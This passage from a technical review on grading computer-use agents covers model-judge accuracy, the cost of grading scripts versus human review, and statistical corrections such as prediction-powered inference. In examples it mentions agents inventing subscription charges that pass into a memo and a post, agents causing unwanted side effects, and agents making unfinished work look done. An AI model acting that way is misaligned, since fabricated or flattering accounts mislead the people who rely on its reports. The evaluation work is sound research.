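| GPT-5.5 | One prompt | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 84.4% |

The best judge on the hard set scored 80.9%, but the items in that set were selected because other judges struggled with them. The same judge scored 92.6% on the simple set. Compared with judging from a single prompt, opening files helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open-weight model. The two setups differed in more than file access. For the single prompt, the researchers shrank every screenshot to 512 by 332 pixels, which may have made small text hard to read. Qwen's balanced accuracy also varied with the software around it, from 71.6% in one coding agent to 51.2% in another.

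Judges with similar balanced accuracy can give very different scores. Suppose an agent completes 20% of its tasks and the error rates on the hard set apply. The estimated success rate would be 22% with GPT-5.5 opening files and 50% with Qwen using one prompt. If the agent improved to 80%, the estimates would be 59% and 83%. GPT-5.5 would therefore underestimate the stronger agent by 21 percentage points, and Qwen would overestimate the weaker one by 30. The other two estimates would be within 3 points of the true rate.

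### Side effects and the limits of the test

The judges also had to classify the failures they found. Unwanted side effects were the hardest to identify. GPT-5.5 identified 24.1% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 identified 12.1%, and the other eight judges that opened files did worse. In one example, the agent completed its work but sent an update to a Slack channel for the entire staff. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run, and GPT-5.5 failed it.

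A judge with a low figure here may still have failed the remaining runs with side effects but called the problem a misunderstanding. The hard set has 301 failures, 107 of them side effects, and GPT-5.5 accepted only about 30 of the 301. Even if all 30 had side effects, it would have rejected about 77 of the 107, or 72%. GPT-5.5 is therefore much better at rejecting runs with side effects than at identifying side effects as the reason.

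Swapped instructions produce subtle failures, but real agents also crash, repeat themselves and give up, which is often easier to see. The benchmark may therefore make judges look worse than they would on a normal mix of runs. However, its successes are probably clearer than those in ordinary use, which may make judges look better. Of the 850 recordings paired with their own instructions, the reviewers excluded 327 as possible successes because they could not resolve doubts about them.

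The judges saw only screenshots and actions, so AgentHorizon does not test whether inspecting the machine would help on long tasks. Lù and colleagues also did not measure agreement between independent annotators, so it is unclear how far GPT-5.5's 80.9% is below what a careful person would achieve on the same recordings.

### Errors that start in another application

On longer workflows, a judge may have to trace an error back through several applications. *OS-RecoveryEval*, the benchmark in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, includes 619 failed runs by six agents on tasks that average about 60 steps. More than two-thirds of its cases involve several applications. The typical error went unnoticed for 17 steps, and 60% of the errors became apparent only at the last step.

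In one run, the agent had to audit a user's subscriptions. At step 14 it skipped seven real payment profiles and invented the charges. It then put the invented figures into a saved memo and, 50 steps later, into a draft post. The memo and the post agree, so someone who reads only the end of the run has no reason to doubt them. A judge that gets only the last 15 screenshots could not see the mistake.

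The study's own judge marks each requirement separately and can use the recording and the final state of the machine. This would help with the subscriptions, because the memo can be compared with the real payment records, which are still there. The judge still has to find the right records, which the agents themselves usually failed to do. When they took over a run with an error in an earlier application, they returned to that application in only 33% of cases.

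### Why the results differ

The judges' accuracy ranges from no better than guessing to well over 90%, partly depending on the model used. Rosset and colleagues kept the Universal Verifier's criteria fixed and changed only the model that applied them. Newer models tended to be stricter, but the strictest also rejected the most successful runs. GPT-4o wrongly passed 34% of failed runs and wrongly failed 14% of successful ones. GPT-5.2 passed no failed runs but wrongly failed 28% of successful ones. GPT-5.1 had the best balance, wrongly passing 12% of failed runs and wrongly failing 14% of successful ones.

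The results suggest that both the verifier's design and its model contribute to its advantage, although the paper credits the design and not the model. On the in-house runs, the verifier had a kappa of 0.53 with GPT-4o throughout, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o. The verifier's false-pass rate with GPT-4o was still 36%, so the near-zero rate also requires a strict model. Some of the variation in kappa is due to chance, since it ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 between repeated runs of the verifier with identical prompts.

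The evidence a judge sees matters more when tasks are longer and failures are subtler. On OSWorld, a judge that saw only the final screenshot was right about 74% of the time. On AgentHorizon's recordings, a judge given only the instruction and the final screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49%, no better than guessing. The final screen looks right in both recordings in a pair, and the difference usually appears partway through. Cui and colleagues found that judges reading the recording became less accurate as the agent's step limit increased, whereas VAGEN's accuracy stayed about the same.

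Studies also differ in how they define success, such as whether a side effect counts as a failure. The definition can change measured agreement a lot, even within one study. Im compared the same GPT-4.1 mini verdicts with several human labels. The verdicts matched the labels on 67% of runs when the label covered policy, 58% when it covered the task, and 50% when it required the run to be right in every respect.

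Some studies measure agreement on whole runs and others on single requirements. In OSWorld 2.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people on 98.5% of the checkpoints that need a model to judge them. This figure is not comparable with those for whole runs, which are all far lower. A judge that marks 20 requirements with 98.5% accuracy and independent errors would get all 20 right on only 74% of runs.

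## What grading costs and how to combine cheap and human grades

Someone has to write and test a grading script before using it, but each grade then costs almost nothing. A human reviewer needs little preparation but costs about the same for every run. A model judge falls in between, because developers have to write a prompt, test it against human labels, and then pay for each verdict. The cheapest choice depends mainly on how many runs of the same task need grading.

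### What it costs to build the scripts

Xie and colleagues put about 1,800 hours into OSWorld's 369 tasks, or 4.9 hours per task. Nine computer science students did the work over three months. For an average task, the setup took about one hour, and writing and examining the evaluator took about two. Workflow tasks, which span several applications, took three times as long as tasks in a single application:

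| Work | Tasks | Hours | Hours per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, single-application tasks | 268 | 650 | 2.4 |
| OSWorld, workflow tasks | 101 | 750 | 7.4 |
| OSWorld, double-checking | 369 | 400 | 1.1 |
| OS-Omni, annotation and double-checking | 300 | 2,800 | 9.3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | not published | – |

The fourth row comes from *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows on desktops, phones and the web. Thirty graduate students built it in two months.

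*OSWorld 2.0* describes how its tasks were built and says that adding more remains costly, but it doesn't give the hours involved. Yu (2026), who supervised the project, says it took over 20 people more than a year, which can't be converted into hours without knowing how much of their time they spent on it. By a rough estimate, the two people who test each task by completing it need three hours between them for a typical task, which is already more time than a whole evaluator took in OSWorld.

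Repairing a benchmark can take as much work as building it. About ten people spent two months fixing OSWorld. That is about 3,200 hours if they worked full time and 1,600 if they worked half time, which is still close to the 1,800 hours spent building it. XLANG Lab advises future benchmark builders to budget significantly more time and people for maintenance.

Automation reduces the effort of writing test tasks. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a pipeline that turned recorded programming sessions into 242 tasks at 1.77 "active worker hours" each, which appear to measure the running time of parallel software processes rather than people's time. The same paper cites over 40 hours of maintainers' effort per task for FrontierCode, a human-written programming benchmark. But *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey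 of robotics benchmarks, proposes that automation mostly shifts effort from writing tasks to validating and repairing them. The faults in model-written scripts at Scale AI and in *Veritas* are consistent with this, since finding them took deliberate testing.

### What each further grade costs

The most detailed accounts of human work come from AgentHorizon, the set of paired desktop recordings. Lù and colleagues report 7.15 hours per recording:

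- 4.00 hours to design and record the task
- 1.70 hours for a first review
- 0.25 hours to check and label the mistakes
- 1.20 hours for a second review

The 850 recordings took about 6,080 hours in total, three times the original estimate of 1,960, because calibrating the labels led to extra rounds of review. The recordings last 12 minutes on average, so the three reviews took about 16 times as long as watching each recording once.

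These hours were spent on reference labels for a benchmark, and reviewing a new agent run may take more or less time. The quarter-hour check is probably closest to giving a single verdict, since reviewers compared a finished recording with an instruction. But they knew the pair was meant to be a failure, which makes the check easier. A 300-step run full of detours could take much longer, while a run that crashes at step 10 takes a minute or two. *MAADBench* (2026), which compares labelling costs for records of multi-agent systems, calculates 27.5 minutes per record for one dataset. At its assumed wage of $20 an hour, that comes to $9.20 per record, compared with $38 for another dataset.

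Model judges are far cheaper. The table compares them with human review at an assumed wage of $40 an hour, and with the cost of producing the run in the first place:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| One OSWorld 2.0 run by GPT-5.5 | about $25.50 |
| One OSWorld 2.0 run by Claude Opus 4.8 | about $72 to $76 |
| Verdict by GPT-5.5 on an AgentHorizon recording | $0.40 |
| Verdict by Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.62 |
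| Verdict by Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.66 |
| Human review, 15 minutes | $10 |
| Human review, 3.15 hours | $126 |

A verdict from one of these judges would add between 0.5% and 2.6% to the cost of the run. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because OSWorld 2.0 runs are often longer than AgentHorizon's recordings. The judges also keep costs down by opening few screenshots. Claude Opus 4.7 opened about 8 per recording on average, GPT-5.5 about 12 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 30.

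Human review can cost nearly as much as the runs. One pass over OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks costs about $2,750 with GPT-5.5, and half an hour of human review per run would add $2,160. Published run costs may leave out grading. For example, *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents work, excludes hosting, setup and separate verification calls from its model costs.

### When a script becomes cheaper than human review

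Suppose a script takes $F$ hours to write and test, and a person needs $t$ hours to review one run. If both people earn the same, the wage cancels out and the costs are equal after

$$n = \frac{F}{t}$$

runs of that task. The hours spent on the instruction and the starting files don't belong in $F$, because a human grader needs those too.

Take a long task whose script takes 20 hours, which is an assumption, since no figure exists for OSWorld 2.0. At $40 an hour the script costs $800. A half-hour review costs $20, so the script is cheaper from the 41st run onwards. If repairs later take another ten hours, the threshold rises to 60 runs. Other assumptions give very different answers:

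| Hours to write and test the script | 15-minute review | 30-minute review | 3.15-hour review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (OSWorld's average) | 8 runs | 4 runs | 1 run |
| 20 (assumed) | 80 runs | 40 runs | 7 runs |
| 40 (assumed) | 160 runs | 80 runs | 13 runs |

A public benchmark reaches these numbers quickly. *OSWorld 2.0* reports main results for nine configurations, so each script had graded at least nine runs by publication, and companies have since added many more. A firm that wants to compare three agents once on its own office work would usually do better to have people review the runs.

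Cost is a much weaker reason to write a script when the alternative is a model judge. At $0.66 per verdict, a judge could grade about 1,200 runs of the task for the $800 the script cost. The developers also have to test the judge against human labels, but they can spread that expense over all the tasks. The better reason to write a script is that it can read hidden state and gives the same verdict every time.

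### Correcting a score for known error rates

A cheap grader's errors do less harm if its developers know how common they are. Write $p$ for the agent's true success rate, $a$ for the grader's false-pass rate and $f$ for its false-fail rate. The reported score $s$ then has two parts, the successes that the grader recognises and the failures that it lets through:

$$s = p(1-f) + (1-p)a$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $s = a + p(1-a-f)$, and therefore

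$$p = \frac{s-a}{1-a-f}$$

For example, if a judge passes 5% of failed runs and fails 15% of successful ones, a reported success rate of 40% corresponds to a true rate of (0.40 − 0.05)/0.80, or about 44%. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to model judges. They also show that the uncorrected score is too high when the true success rate is below $a/(a+f)$ and too low when it is above. For this judge, the threshold is 25%. Because the uncorrected score would overstate low success rates and understate high ones, it would make progress look smaller than it was.

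The error rates come from human labels, and they are themselves uncertain. With $n$ runs graded by the judge alone, $m_0$ human-labelled failures and $m_1$ human-labelled successes, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{s(1-s)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_1}}{(1-a-f)^2}$$

A poor judge makes the denominator small, which increases the standard error. If $a$ and $f$ add up to 0.8, the standard error is five times that of the numerator alone.

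Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. Their judge passes 30% of failures, fails 10% of successes and reports a score of 30%. This case is unusually easy because the corrected success rate is zero, and the interval is cut off there. At a reported score of 50%, by the variance formula, the same precision requires nearly 900 labels, split evenly between successes and failures. People could get equally precise results without a judge by labelling a random sample of about 340 of the agent's own runs. A judge this inaccurate saves human work only if its developers can reuse the same labels for many agents.

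### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a more efficient method, prediction-powered inference, in *Science*, in 2023. It starts with the average cheap grade over many runs. People then label a random sample, and the average difference between their grades and the cheap ones corrects the first figure. *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls this correction the "rectifier". With $J$ for the judge's grade and $H$ for the person's, each 1 or 0, the estimate is

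$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j - J_j)$$

where $N$ is the number of runs with only a cheap grade and $n$ is the number that people have also labelled.

Suppose an agent has made 1,100 runs on different tasks. A person reviews 100 of them, chosen at random, and the judge passes 42% of the other 1,000. The 100 reviewed runs look like this:

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure | Total |
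|---|---|---|---|
| Person: success | 38 | 9 | 47 |
| Person: failure | 3 | 50 | 53 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

The judge wrongly failed nine runs and wrongly passed three, so the average difference is (9 − 3)/100, or 6 points. The estimate is 42% + 6% = 48%.

For the interval, the differences are +1 in nine runs, −1 in three and 0 in 88, which gives a variance of 0.116. The judge's grades on the other runs have a variance of 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.244. The standard error is

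$$\sqrt{\frac{0.116}{100} + \frac{0.244}{1000}} = 0.0375$$

and the 95% interval is 48% plus or minus 7.4 points. The human labels alone have a variance of 0.249, more than twice that of the differences, so they would give a wider interval from the same 100 reviews.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 42.0% | 38.9% to 45.1% |
| 100 human labels alone | 47.0% | 37.2% to 56.8% |
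| Error-rate correction | 48.3% | 39.0% to 57.7% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 48.0% | 40.6% to 55.4% |
| The same, with a tuned weight | 47.7% | 41.0% to 54.4% |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest only because it doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. The error-rate correction barely improves on the human labels alone, because it uses the labelled sample only to estimate the two error rates and does not use the sample's success rate of 47 out of 100 randomly chosen runs.

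The last row uses a refinement called PPI++, which starts from the human average and adds the judge's information with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{H}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\left(\bar{J}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar{J}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

Setting the weight $\lambda$ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's grades. Here the best weight is about 0.7, which gives an estimate as precise as one from about 210 human labels alone.

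The weight matters most when the judge is bad. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, passed nearly every run in Im's test. The differences between its grades and the human labels would have a variance of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for the labels themselves, so the basic method would give a wider interval than using the human labels alone.

Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so if reviewers tend to miss the same failures, the corrected score will be too high. The intervals also assume that the runs are independent. If the 1,100 runs were five attempts at each of 220 tasks, a faulty script could make the same error on all five attempts at a task, so the developers should sample whole tasks instead of individual runs.

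### When error rates differ between agents

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them avoids the expense of labelling 100 runs for every new agent. Lee and colleagues show that the error-rate correction still works when the new agent succeeds more or less often than the old one, as long as the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for both.

Suppose the judge fails 15% of successful runs by either agent. It passes 5% of the first agent's failures but 20% of the second's, perhaps because the second describes unfinished work more convincingly. The first agent truly succeeds on 50% of tasks and the second on 45%:

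| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Reported score | 45.0% | 49.3% |
| Corrected with the first agent's error rates | 50.0% | 55.3% |

The raw scores put the worse agent ahead by about 4 points. The correction divides that lead by $1-a-f$, which widens it to about 5 points. The worse the judge, the more the correction widens the lead.

Fiedler (2026) found this with real models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, where two judges graded answers to exam questions by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For the judge Gemma 4 31B, $1-a-f$ was similar for both models on mathematics, at 0.64 and 0.67, but on biology it was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen. In biology, the harder subject, a comparison using shared error rates ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. The judge and models were the same in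 both subjects, so labels from one kind of task may not transfer to another either.

Fiedler recommends measuring $1-a-f$ separately for each model before sharing error rates across models, which uses up part of the saving. Even if the measured difference between models is compatible with zero, a small true difference can still reverse a close comparison. Prediction-powered inference mostly avoids this problem because it uses a fresh random sample from each agent.

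Neither study tested these corrections on computer-use agents. Lee and colleagues used votes on chatbot answers, and Fiedler used exam questions. Assuming that a grader has the same error rates for every agent is probably even less safe with computer-use agents, since some work through code and others through the screen, and some cheat far more than others. For instance, the Universal Verifier's error rates did not hold for the agent based on GPT-5.

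### How to spend 100 human reviews

People can review runs at random, review only the failures, or concentrate on runs where two cheap graders disagree. To compare these plans, suppose a script has graded 1,000 runs by one agent and passed 400. Twenty of the passes and 60 of the failures are wrong, so the true success rate is 44%. A model judge gives a different verdict from the script on 150 runs, including 15 of the 20 wrong passes and 45 of the 60 wrong failures. The developers know only the two sets of verdicts.

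| Plan for 100 reviews | Script errors found, on average | Estimate of the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8 | 44%, give or take 5.2 points |
| Failures only | 10 | None; the corrected score averages 46% |
| Disagreements only | 40 | None without an assumption about the other 850 runs |
| 40 disagreements and 60 agreements | 17 | 44%, give or take 4.0 points |

The developers can use a random sample to make every estimate they might want, including the true success rate, the false-pass rate and the false-fail rate. But the sample would contain few errors, and with about two false passes, the estimate of the false-pass rate would be very rough.

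Reviewing only failures gives the best estimate of how many failure verdicts are wrong. It misses false passes, so the corrected score here is 2 points too high on average. This plan suits a developer who wants to stop a script from rejecting good work.

Disagreements are the best place to look for faulty scripts, because 40 of the 100 reviews would turn up an error. But both graders can make the same mistake, such as missing an unwanted email. Assuming that they were right wherever they agreed would give a success rate of 43% in this example, which is close to the true rate, but the developers couldn't know this.

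The mixed plan fixes this by also sampling the agreements. The developers have to weight the results, because 40 reviewed disagreements stand for 150 runs and 60 reviewed agreements stand for 850. Simply pooling the reviews would suggest that the script is wrong 17% of the time, when the true figure is 8%. With the weights, the average correction is

$$0.15 \times 0.20 + 0.85 \times 0.012 = 0.04$$

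which raises the script's 40% to 44%. The smaller margin comes with a catch. Only 20 of the 850 agreed runs contain an error, so about one time in four the 60 reviews would find none. The calculated interval would then be too narrow. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) develops a more flexible version, in which every item has a known chance of selection and the uncertain ones have a higher chance.

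In Dong and colleagues' audit of failed runs, people reviewed every case where the two models disagreed, plus a sample of cases where they agreed, chosen to cover different benchmarks and verdicts.

*SimuHome* (2025), a benchmark of agents that control smart homes, checked its model judge with both a random sample and a review of failures. On 70 random runs, the judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.83, compared with 0.91 between people. A manual review of 155 failure verdicts found five mistakes, or 3.2%. Only the random sample could reveal false passes, and 70 runs are too few to measure a low rate of them. If the judge passed 40 of those runs and people agreed with every pass, up to about 7% of its passes could still be wrong.
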